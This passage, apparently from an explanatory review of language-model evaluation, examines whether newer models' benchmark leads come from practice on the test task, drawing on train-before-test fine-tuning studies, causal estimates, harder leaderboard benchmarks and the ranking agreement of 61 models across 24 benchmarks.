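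However, cloze holds down strong models' scores, which makes the missing gap less conclusive. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge as multiple choice but only 69.0% under cloze. If newer models really did know more, cloze could hide some of the difference.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the format matters for 22 newer models, without solved examples in the prompt.

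| Average accuracy | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Part of the reason is that some questions make no sense without their options. "Which of the following is a mammal?" has no natural continuation, and a model cannot judge "none of the above" without seeing the other options. Cloze suits HellaSwag because its items are sentences to continue, which is what models learn to do in pretraining.

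These averages allow a rough estimate of how much cloze could shrink the gap between newer and older models. On MMLU, the models scored 38.6 points above chance with multiple choice and 15.1 points above it with cloze, a ratio of about 2.6. If the newer models' 6.8-point lead had come entirely from knowledge, and cloze shrank all differences by the same ratio, a lead of about 2.7 points should have remained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a lead of 0.8 points. The estimate is crude because the two groups of researchers used different models and prompts, but it suggests that this shrinking explains only part of the drop in the lead.

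HellaSwag gives the clearest evidence because cloze is the more sensitive format for that benchmark. A real difference in common sense should have shown up under cloze, but the gap was only about one point.

Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model in both the lettered and cloze formats and keeping the better result, so that weak models can be scored on cloze without requiring the same of strong ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer cloze for predicting large models' scores from those of small models. Neither recommendation helps with GSM8K, which has no answer options.

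### Could the newer models have memorised the answers?

Almost all the older models came out after MMLU and GSM8K, so their developers could have let test questions into the training data as easily as the developers of newer models. This weakens contamination as a simpler explanation of the newer models' lead, even though both benchmarks had been public for years and their questions had more chances to end up in newer models' training data.

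The format experiment makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the newer models' lead. If a newer model had memorised an ARC question together with its answer, "carbon dioxide", cloze evaluation should reward this at least as well as multiple choice does, because it measures the probability the model assigns to that exact text. But the newer models had no lead under cloze evaluation.

This argument could fail if a leaked copy gave the options and then only the letter, because a model might then remember "B" without the answer text becoming more likely. MMLU questions normally circulate with lettered options, so cloze scores for MMLU cannot rule this out. This explanation is less plausible for ARC and HellaSwag, because the researchers reworded those questions themselves.

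The effect of fine-tuning is better evidence against memorisation. The older models learned from the practice questions how to answer multiple-choice questions, but not which answers were correct on MMLU, so a lead based on remembered items should have survived. It did not. For the same reason, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues seem too generous to their method when they write, in the longer version, that the adjustment gives fair comparisons whether the lead comes from memory or from skill with the format. Shared practice can equalise skill, but it cannot give every model the same leaked answers.

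*LeakScale* (2026) uses the logic of a controlled trial to measure the effect of contamination. Each task has four plausible options, and a private association that nobody could work out determines which is correct, so practice with other multiple-choice questions would not help. Some models train on one half of the tasks and others on the other half, and the difference in score measures the effect of exposure. This approach also separates exposure to a question from benefiting from it, since a model can train on a question and answer it no better afterwards.

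Memorisation may be a bigger problem for today's models than for those of 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Train-before-test would probably not remove the part of such models' lead that comes from memorisation.

### A causal model of the gap

To say how much of the lead came from practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote down a causal model with four variables:

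- N, whether the model is newer
- C, its pretraining compute
- T, how much it has trained on the test task
- A, its accuracy

They assume that a model's date affects its compute, its amount of practice and its accuracy. Compute also affects practice, since a larger pretraining corpus may contain more exam-like text, and both compute and practice affect accuracy. In equations,

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

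Here f and g are piecewise linear functions of log C, with breaks at 10²² and 10²³ operations. φ is the extra practice that newer models have had, and γ is the accuracy gained per unit of practice. ψ is the direct effect of date, meaning any advantage of newer models that comes from neither compute nor practice. η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise terms.

The difficulty is that nobody outside the companies can observe T. Fine-tuning gets around this because it changes T. If it brings every model to the same level t, accuracy afterwards is

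A′ = g(C) + ψN + γt + η + ε′

The term γt is now the same for all models. Any remaining difference between newer and older models of equal compute must be ψ. Subtracting A′ from A cancels everything except practice, compute and noise:

A − A′ = γT − γt + noise = γφN + γf(C) − γt + noise

The coefficient on N is now γφ, the extra practice multiplied by its value. This is the indirect effect of date through practice.

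In an invented example, fine-tuning raises an older model's score from 45% to 56%, and a newer model's, with the same compute, from 53% to 57%. The newer model's lead shrinks from 8 points to 1, so 7 points of the original lead came through practice and 1 point was direct.

The table gives the real estimates, with 95% intervals calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval, in points |
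|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, through practice | 0.071 | 0.018 | 3.6 to 10.6 |
| MMLU, direct | −0.004 | 0.009 | −2.2 to 1.4 |
| GSM8K, through practice | 0.168 | 0.032 | 10.5 to 23.1 |
| GSM8K, direct | 0.000 | 0.032 | −6.3 to 6.3 |

The effect through practice is large and significant on both benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no evidence that anything else contributed to the newer models' improvement. This finding is quite informative on MMLU, because the interval is only about 1.8 points either side of the estimate.

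The GSM8K result is much less conclusive. The estimate is zero, but the interval extends 6.3 points in each direction, so newer models could still have a real advantage of five or six points in school mathematics, nearly a third of the original 19-point gap.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of curve. The causal model explains 76% of the variation in adjusted GSM8K scores, while the main regression, with its flat section and single slope, explains 96%. A closer fit would probably have given a narrower interval. But the calculation treats 56 models from far fewer families as a large sample, which tends to make intervals too narrow.

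The equations also give a unit of practice the same effect on every model. Practice probably helps most when a model has the relevant knowledge but cannot yet use it in the required format. This matters less because the models being compared have similar compute, but it is another reason not to treat the estimates as accurate to three decimal places.

### Does practice saturate?

The causal model assumes saturation, meaning that enough fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of T, however much practice it has already had.

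The experiment with practised copies supports this. After the further fine-tuning, the copies had trained on the practice data one more time than the control models, and the extra pass made a difference of only about half a point.

The older models' catching up is also evidence for it, unless the newer models kept an advantage from practice but were worse in some other way by about the same amount. There is no obvious reason to expect that.

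The measurements taken during fine-tuning are less reassuring. On both benchmarks, the compute needed to score above chance was still falling at the last measurement. But that measurement came early, after 64,000 examples for MMLU and 320,000 for GSM8K, while three full passes are about 300,000 and 1.8 million examples. The measurements also track the compute level at which small models begin to improve, which can keep changing after larger models have stopped gaining.

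Even a clear plateau might be caused by the practice data rather than the task. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a large and varied collection of reasoning problems of mixed quality. Doubling this data only raised the average score across their tests from 32.8 to 33.0, and the mathematics score fell. But when they used only examples with long answers, the average was 42.7, and the mathematics score was more than twice as high.

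Akter and colleagues also found that poor fine-tuning data could hide what a model had gained in pretraining. Models with reasoning problems in their pretraining scored 30.9 in mathematics after fine-tuning on the mixed data, while a model without such pretraining scored 42.8 after fine-tuning on a smaller, better set. An evaluator who gave every model the mixed data would have underestimated what the better-prepared models could do.

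The saturation assumption would fail in a way that matters if the shared data held all models to a similar level, while better data would lift the newer ones further. In the 56-model comparison, the newer models mostly gained a little from fine-tuning, so it probably did not lower their scores. It is harder to tell whether other data would have raised them more. Repeating the GSM8K comparison with an unrelated set of mathematics problems would test this directly. A lead for the newer models on the second set would contradict the assumption.

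### Is late fine-tuning like practice during pretraining?

The newer models had much of their practice during pretraining, mixed in with ordinary text, while the older models got theirs at the end. In the causal model, the two are equivalent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and their evidence for it is that the classifier could not tell practised older models from newer ones.

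*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* changed the pretraining data directly, training more than 500 models to compare ways of choosing web documents. One method removed text that overlapped with the test sets and chose documents that resembled benchmark training examples. Models trained this way reached a given score with less than half the compute needed with a strong existing filter. So pretraining on material related to the tests raises scores even without contamination. But the documents were ordinary web pages, which probably taught knowledge as well as familiarity with the task. When documents were chosen for their similarity to 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well as with the existing filter.

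That leaves open whether later fine-tuning can make up for missing early practice. For reasoning, Akter and colleagues found that it often cannot. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, so pretraining compute was equal. Reasoning problems made up 20% of the data for three of the models and were absent from the data for the fourth. They then trained all four further on reasoning problems.

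| Reasoning data in pretraining | Later fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 26.6 |
| None | Doubled | 34.0 |
| Small, high quality | Standard | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | Standard | 46.7 |
| Both kinds | Standard | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning helped the unprepared model, but it still trailed the prepared models overall. It matched the weakest of them in science and fell furthest behind in code. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems correctly, the model with both kinds of data scored 93.1% on GSM8K and the unprepared one scored 83.8%.

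This is a serious problem for any general claim that fine-tuning undoes differences in how much practice models have had, but it does not overturn the result for the 56 models. Two hundred billion tokens is more than 300 times the mathematics practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each model, and at that scale the data presumably teaches mathematics and science as well as the style of the questions. A model trained on that much data may therefore be better in the sense most people care about.

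It can also matter when a model is trained on the same data. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers at the company DatologyAI used collections of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each about 300 million tokens. They mixed one collection into the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on the same collection. They trained a comparison model on the collection only in fine-tuning. To give the comparison model a fair chance to catch up, they tuned the learning rate for both models and stopped training when the results got worse.

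The model without early exposure did not quite catch up. Early exposure reduced the final prediction error by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but for music the comparison model needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to do equally well. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A model that trains only on a small collection soon starts to learn its particular examples, and mixing in general text slows this down. The benefit was largest for material unlike ordinary web text, so it should be small for plain-language exam questions and larger for specialised notation.

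*Physics of Language Models* (2026) goes further, reporting that a short period of training at the end cannot add a new reasoning skill, and that even training all the parameters fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. Choosing a letter is evidently not such a skill, since the older models improved markedly after training on a few thousand examples. School mathematics may lie between the two.

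The distinction matters more as developers move reasoning data to earlier stages of training. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on instruction data and worked reasoning in a middle stage, and that Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining included examples in the style of fine-tuning data. In the paper's experiments with a very small network, training on a mixture of single facts and chains of reasoning worked better than training on either alone. Early reasoning data may therefore teach a model to combine what it knows, beyond making it familiar with a test.

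If early practice on task data has benefits that later practice cannot supply, the newer models keep a lead after fine-tuning, and the causal model treats that lead as a direct effect even though task data produced it. A remaining gap could therefore come from better general training or from early practice. For the 2024 models, the interval on MMLU limits the lead from early practice to about 1.4 points. On GSM8K, where lasting benefits are more plausible, the limit is about six points.

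## Harder benchmarks and chat models, where part of the gap remained

In June 2024 Hugging Face gave the best-known open leaderboard a new set of benchmarks. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had caught up with the human baseline on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. The company defined contamination as training on test items or on data "very similar to benchmark data", so its complaint also covered training on the test task.

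Harder benchmarks are a good place to check whether newer models are better at difficult work. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report how their 56 base models did on five of the six new benchmarks. They left out the sixth, IFEval, because it tests instruction following, which base models have not been tuned for. The answer formats in the table come from Hugging Face's documentation.

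| Benchmark | What it tests | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge, with more reasoning than MMLU | 10 options |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry, with questions by PhD-level experts | 4 options |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories of around 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | 2, 3 or 5 options |
| BBH | A mixture of logic, arithmetic, language and world knowledge | 2 to 19 options |
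| MATH Level 5 | The hardest high-school competition problems in the MATH collection | Written answer that must match exactly |

The researchers reused models they had already fine-tuned, without training them further. For MATH Level 5, they used the models trained on mathematics problems, and for the other four benchmarks, the ones trained on multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore also tests how far that fine-tuning carries over to benchmarks it wasn't chosen for.

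### What fine-tuning removed

| | θ, direct evaluation | Size of θ after fine-tuning | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.036 | 0.024 | 33% |
| GPQA | 0.014 | 0.002 | Nearly all |
| MuSR | 0.015 | 0.000 | All |
| BBH | 0.025 | 0.015 | 40% |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 19% |

Newer models led significantly on all five benchmarks at equal compute. After fine-tuning, the lead was still significant on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 but not on the other three. (The paper's text gives 19% for MMLU-Pro and 33% for MATH Level 5, but its plotted values show that these are the wrong way round.)

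The direct leads are much smaller than the 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but scores on the harder benchmarks are also closer together. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided each lead by the gap between the best and worst models' scores. By that measure, the leads range from 9.7% on BBH to 14.5% on GPQA, compared with 15.3% on MMLU and 25.0% on GSM8K. Newer models' relative leads on GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro were about as large as on MMLU, while their relative leads on the other two were somewhat smaller.

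Train-before-test seems to have worked most cleanly on GPQA and MuSR, where fine-tuning removed the newer models' small but significant lead. This is good evidence that practice had produced the lead. However, these were also the benchmarks on which the models could do least. The GPQA figures imply that only about 10 points separated the best model from the worst, and Hugging Face noted that most models of the time scored close to random on GPQA and that few beat random guessing on MuSR. The result is therefore poor evidence that newer and older models were equally good at graduate-level science, because hardly any of them could do it.

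Models have improved a lot since. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports 72.5% on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The test set-up differs from the leaderboard's, but on the leaderboard's version the best and worst of the 56 models were only about 26 points apart. Repeating the GPQA and MuSR comparisons with models that can answer the questions would be a much better test.

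### Ten options and little LaTeX

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the lead remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 because the practice data didn't match those tests closely enough. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models learned to answer with A, B, C or D but rarely saw an E, F or G. MATH problems contain a lot of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, but the mathematics practice data contained much less.

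The other benchmarks roughly fit this account. The lead disappeared on GPQA, which has four options per question, and on MuSR, which has at most five. It shrank by less than half on BBH, where 12 of the 24 subtasks in Hugging Face's documentation offer more than four options. MuSR is an imperfect fit because its stories are much longer than almost anything in the practice data, which the researchers cut off at 600 tokens. If the lead on MuSR really closed, a mismatch in length evidently matters less than one in answer format.

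BBH also allows a further test of this account without new training. If the account is right, the remaining lead should come mostly from the 12 subtasks with more than four options. Those subtasks may also be harder in other ways, so the result would be weak evidence at best.

As a check on MMLU-Pro, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomly discarded six of the nine wrong options from every question, leaving four options, and scored the models again before and after fine-tuning. The lead that remained after fine-tuning fell from 0.024 to 0.016 and was no longer significant. They conclude that more relevant training data might narrow the gap further on both MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5.

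This supports their account, but less strongly than it first appears. Removing wrong options changes what a point of accuracy is worth, because guessing now succeeds 25% of the time instead of 10%. Hugging Face's new leaderboard deals with this by rescaling scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. On that scale, a difference in accuracy is divided by 1 minus the chance rate:

0.024 / 0.90 = 2.7 points with ten options

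0.016 / 0.75 = 2.1 points with four options

| Newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro | Ten options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in accuracy points | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| After fine-tuning, in accuracy points | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Direct, rescaled | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| After fine-tuning, rescaled | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Share removed | 33% | 67% |

Fine-tuning removed twice as large a share of the newer models' lead when the test questions had four options, like the practice questions, as the mismatch account predicts. But most of this difference arises because the direct lead was larger with four options. The rescaled lead that remained after fine-tuning was only about a fifth smaller with four options. The larger direct lead is also a sign of practice, since newer models had presumably seen many four-option questions in pretraining.

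The newer models may still have a lead, even though it is no longer significant. The estimate is 1.6 points in their favour, whereas on MMLU, which also has four answer options, they ended up half a point behind. Something about the harder questions may have preserved part of the lead.

### Practice or real improvement?

Another possibility is that some of the remaining lead is real because newer models had become slightly better at reasoning for the same compute. More questions require reasoning in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, and competition mathematics is almost entirely reasoning. BBH is also largely a reasoning benchmark, and newer models kept a lead of 1.5 points there, though it was not significant. MuSR doesn't fit this pattern, but so few models beat chance on it that a modest difference in reasoning could easily have gone undetected.

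The lead remained on the benchmarks least like the practice data, but better reasoning should also help on those benchmarks. The results therefore fit both explanations, and five benchmarks are too few to tell which is right.

Practice data closer to the test questions would help to distinguish these accounts. Such data is easy to find for MATH, for which *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) lists 12,000 training problems. An evaluator could fine-tune all 56 models on these problems, with solutions in the required notation and answer format, and measure the gap again. If the lead disappeared, the mismatch account would be right. If the lead persisted even as the models got more practice, that would be evidence against the account.

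MMLU-Pro has no standard training set, so an evaluator would have to build one, either by adding six plausible wrong options to each existing practice question or by setting aside some of MMLU-Pro's own questions for training. Adding options is probably better, because it changes the format without teaching the models more about MMLU-Pro's subjects.

Either version should use several training sets. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one small mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the test, varied by over 16% depending on the reasoning data used for fine-tuning. The gap between two groups of models may vary less, since a poor training set may hurt both. But the lead in dispute on MATH Level 5 is only 1.3 points, so a result from a single training set would be weak evidence.

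Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, later did fine-tune every model specifically for each benchmark. They asked whether the model rankings from different benchmarks then agreed.

A lead that remained after well-matched fine-tuning could still come from early practice on task material rather than from better general training. Telling the two apart would require controlling the pretraining data. Researchers could train one model on added task material and another on better-filtered ordinary text, with equal compute, then give both models and a plain baseline the same fine-tuning and compare them. Akter and colleagues came close to this design but varied only the reasoning data. The models in such an experiment would need to be fairly large, because small ones would score near chance on the harder benchmarks however they were trained.

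### Why fresh questions don't solve the problem

Hugging Face chose GPQA partly because its creators restrict access to the questions, which makes them less likely to enter training data. It considered MuSR and MMLU-Pro safe because they were new. These precautions are sensible against contamination, but the results on MuSR and GPQA show that they do little to prevent training on the test task. Newer models led on both, and the lead vanished after fine-tuning on material from other benchmarks.

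Restricting access to GPQA keeps its chemistry questions out of training sets, but developers can still use other four-option chemistry questions. A benchmark's publisher also has to explain what it measures and how. To make results reproducible, Hugging Face published the number of options, the number of solved examples in the prompt and the scoring rule for each task, which is enough to write practice material in the same style. In 2024 developers hardly needed to write any, because the practice that newer models had already had for older benchmarks carried over to the new ones.

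MMLU-Pro is a revised version of MMLU, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in their original form. This probably doesn't explain the newer models' remaining lead, since memorised answers should also have left them ahead on MMLU.

Other organisations have gone further in keeping questions secret or replacing them. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article about the new leaderboard, the testing company Vals.AI wrote private tests for finance and law, and Scale AI set up leaderboards with private questions in languages, mathematics and coding. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues expect that changing a benchmark's questions may do little to counter the effects of practice. A well-practised model keeps its advantage if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, and the same is true of secret questions.

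Some benchmarks with hidden tests encourage practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to the ARC science questions. It keeps test tasks hidden but includes 400 public training tasks that demonstrate the format. Every developer starts with the same material, as with GLUE, but can create as much more as they want.

Checking the training data for copied questions has the same limitation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from benchmarks that included Terminal-Bench, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Even if such a search finds nothing, a model trained on hundreds of other command-line tasks has had practice that an older model may have lacked.

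An unfamiliar type of task would allow a fairer comparison between models, at least until developers began to prepare for it. It would also bring back the problem seen with Pythia on MMLU, where chance-level scores gave little information about what the models had learned.

### Instruction-tuned and chat models

Most people use chat models rather than base models. Chat models have already had a good deal of fine-tuning, which might be expected to even out how much practice older and newer models have had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models on MMLU and GSM8K, then gave them all the same additional fine-tuning.

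| Size of θ | Base models, direct | Base models, after fine-tuning | Chat models, direct | Chat models, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 0.191 | 0.005 | 0.154 | 0.027 |

Newer chat models had a somewhat smaller lead over older ones than newer base models did, and the shared fine-tuning removed nearly all of it on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that performance "equalizes" on both benchmarks. This slightly overstates the result on GSM8K, where more than four-fifths of the lead disappeared but 2.7 points remained, about five times the remaining gap for base models. The chat-model sample is also smaller and less varied. Only 13 of the listed models date from before November 2023, and they come from five families.

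The researchers expected a smaller direct gap because instruction-tuning datasets usually contain some benchmark material, so even the older chat models had trained on it a little. They explain the large gap they found by a change in developers' aims. In the first half of 2023, the developers of chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat cared mainly about whether people preferred their models' answers in conversation. Meta's report on Llama 2 included no benchmark results for the chat versions. By 2024, developers were explicitly using this later stage of training to raise benchmark scores.

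This explanation is plausible and fits what developers published, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. Their list includes chat and instruct versions of the same RedPajama base models, which could be used for a small test of whether the versions tuned for conversation do worse in direct evaluation and catch up after fine-tuning, as they should if the explanation is right.

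Chat tuning can also lower a benchmark score. On Hugging Face's rescaled version of GPQA, Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 as a base model and 4.92 after Meta's instruction tuning. Hugging Face also found that some chat models did considerably worse than their base versions on MATH, apparently because they had become too wordy. A fault in its old GSM8K scoring had penalised wordy models as well. If the older chat models were wordier, answer style may explain part of their deficit on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same worked solutions would also remove that disadvantage, which has little to do with how much mathematics the models had practised.

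## Sixty-one models ranked on twenty-four benchmarks

Fine-tuning removed only a third of the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because practice on questions with four options prepares a model poorly for questions with ten. Zhang and colleagues avoided such mismatches by training every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They also asked why benchmarks often rank the same two models in opposite orders, even when the benchmarks test similar skills. If the reason is that each model has practised some tasks and not others, the rankings should agree more once every model has practised for every test.

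Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet, the standard test in that field, had long usually done better on other image benchmarks too. Rankings of language models lost this consistency, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning would bring it back. Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt worked on both this study and the earlier one with 56 base models, so this study extends that work but isn't an independent check of it.

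### Models, benchmarks and training

The 61 models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. There are 26 Qwen models, eight each from the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families, seven Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI, and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Of the 61, 37 are base models and 24 are instruction-tuned versions of them. Only the GPT-2 and Pythia models date from before November 2023, and the Pythia models were trained with little compute by later standards. The study therefore mostly compares newer models with each other and is only a weak test of the recency gap.

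Each benchmark had to have at least 1,000 training examples. Thirty-seven benchmarks in the library of a widely used evaluation program met this condition, and the researchers kept 24 of them.

| Category | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | MNLI, QNLI, RTE, CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, QQP, WiC, ANLI |
| Common sense | Winogrande, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, Social-IQA |
| Question answering | OpenBookQA, NQ-Open, BoolQ, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge |
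| Physics, biology and chemistry | SciQ, PIQA |
| Mathematics | MathQA, GSM8K |
| Medicine | MedMCQA, HeadQA |

Seven of the language-understanding datasets come from GLUE. For those, train-before-test largely restores the old practice in which every research group fine-tuned on the same examples.

For each combination of model and benchmark, the researchers did the following:

1. They took up to 50,000 training examples, plus up to 1,000 validation examples for choosing between versions of the tuned model.
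2. They fine-tuned the model for five passes through the training examples, separately at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵.
3. They scored the saved versions, or checkpoints, on the validation examples and kept the best one.
4. They tested that checkpoint on up to 10,000 test questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.

This gave 61 × 24 = 1,464 tuned models. Choosing on validation data is cleaner than the learning-rate check in the 56-model study, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked the newer models' rates by their test scores. The learning-rate search mattered little, since Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same result in an earlier version of the paper with one fixed rate for everything.

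The fine-tuning was lighter than in the 56-model study, where it could change every parameter. Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and learns a correction to it from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

The researchers set r, the width of the thin matrices, to 8, and α, which scales the correction, to 32. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Training only B and A saves so much memory that most of the work could run on older and smaller processors. It may also teach a task less completely, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a possible reason the rankings still disagreed somewhat at the end.

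For instruction-tuned models, the researchers tried the questions both as plain text and in a conversation format, and kept whichever did better on the validation data. This is fair to chat models, which can do badly just because a prompt isn't in the format they were trained on.

### Kendall's τ

To measure how well two benchmarks agree, the researchers used Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both benchmarks put the pair in the same order:

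τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them C, A, B, D. Four models form six pairs.

| Pair | Better on the first benchmark | Better on the second | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes |
| A and C | A | C | No |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | C | No |
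| B and D | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

So τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, which is two-thirds here. This conversion is useful because τ can make agreement look weaker than it is. At a τ of 0.5, the benchmarks rank three-quarters of the pairs in the same order, and at a τ of 0 they rank half in the same order, as they would by chance.

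### Agreement between benchmarks

The 24 benchmarks form 276 pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculated τ for each pair of benchmarks and averaged the results.

| | Direct, no examples in the prompt | Direct, five examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average τ, all 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs in the same order | 76% | about 80% | 88% |
| Average τ, ten benchmarks with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

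The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. On average, two benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these pairs differently in direct evaluation and about 220 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The published values show that both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. Its agreement with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59, even though both test common sense, and its agreement with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

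The headline increase from 0.52 to 0.76 starts from direct evaluation without examples. Leaderboards for base models have usually put solved examples in the prompt, so the 0.61 measured with examples is a more realistic baseline. Against that baseline, fine-tuning improves the figure by 0.15 rather than 0.24. Zhang and colleagues regard such examples as weaker preparation than fine-tuning, and the results fit that view. Fine-tuning did better than five examples on 89% of benchmark pairs.

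NQ-Open, which asks factual questions and requires the model to write out an answer, changed the most. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks was 0.23 in direct evaluation, 0.44 with five examples and 0.74 after fine-tuning. As released, Qwen 1.5 14B ranked about 50th of 61 models on NQ-Open, just behind Pythia 410M, although Qwen's pretraining had used more than 400 times as much compute. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model rose to about 14th and the Pythia model fell to about 58th. A plausible explanation is that the Qwen model had already learned many of the answers but didn't give them in the form the scorer accepted.

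In this case, direct evaluation made the newer model look worse. A newer model can be unprepared for a benchmark that developers paid less attention to. The 56-model study gives the impression that unequal practice always favours newer models, because it looked mainly at MMLU and GSM8K, which developers cared about.

Rankings from benchmarks in the same category also agreed more after fine-tuning. Average τ rose from 0.54 to 0.75 within language understanding, from 0.61 to 0.83 within question answering, and from 0.55 to 0.84 within mathematics, though the mathematics figure comes from a single pair of benchmarks. Agreement across categories was often nearly as high, such as 0.81 between question answering and common sense. These results show little sign of separate rankings for, say, science and language.

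Some disagreements between rankings are just noise, so Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied when the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Average agreement was then 0.58 in direct evaluation and 0.77 after fine-tuning, so the overall result holds up. The paper reports that agreement improves "in all instances" within and between categories, but there is an exception when ties are counted this way. Agreement between SciQ and PIQA, the two benchmarks in the physics, biology and chemistry category, fell from 0.74 in direct evaluation to 0.64 after fine-tuning.

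### Perplexity

Before benchmarks became the standard, researchers often compared language models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity became less popular because it didn't seem to match how well models did on tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it would match task performance after fine-tuning.

They collected 3,366 Wikipedia articles, 6,001 questions from the StackExchange forums and 44,384 abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. Every model in the study came out before 2025, so none could have seen these texts in pretraining. The researchers measured perplexity in bits per byte. If a model gives a text of n bytes a total probability of P, its score is

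−log₂(P) / n

and lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes the scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The researchers left out the Gemma models because the evaluation program handled them badly. It cut long texts into pieces without adding the special starting token that Gemma needs, and Gemma 7B scored 4.78 on Wikipedia, against 1.07 for the much smaller Pythia 410M.

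| Rankings compared | Direct evaluation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on one kind of text and on another | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity and a benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Perplexity rankings agreed well with each other even before fine-tuning. They agreed with benchmark rankings only after each model was fine-tuned on the relevant kind of text before each perplexity test, and on each benchmark's questions before that benchmark.

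The researchers also compared perplexity *before* fine-tuning with benchmark scores *after* it, and found a τ of 0.78 for base models. This addresses the worry that fine-tuning might create the agreement by making the models more alike. Fine-tuning cannot have influenced a measurement taken beforehand, so the ranking after fine-tuning must reflect something in which the models already differed. The result also suggests a shortcut for ranking base models, since measuring perplexity on fresh text requires no training.

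τ was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The shortcut therefore doesn't work for the kind of model most people use.

### One component

The scores form a table of 24 benchmarks by 61 models. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find how many separate differences between models are needed to explain the scores.

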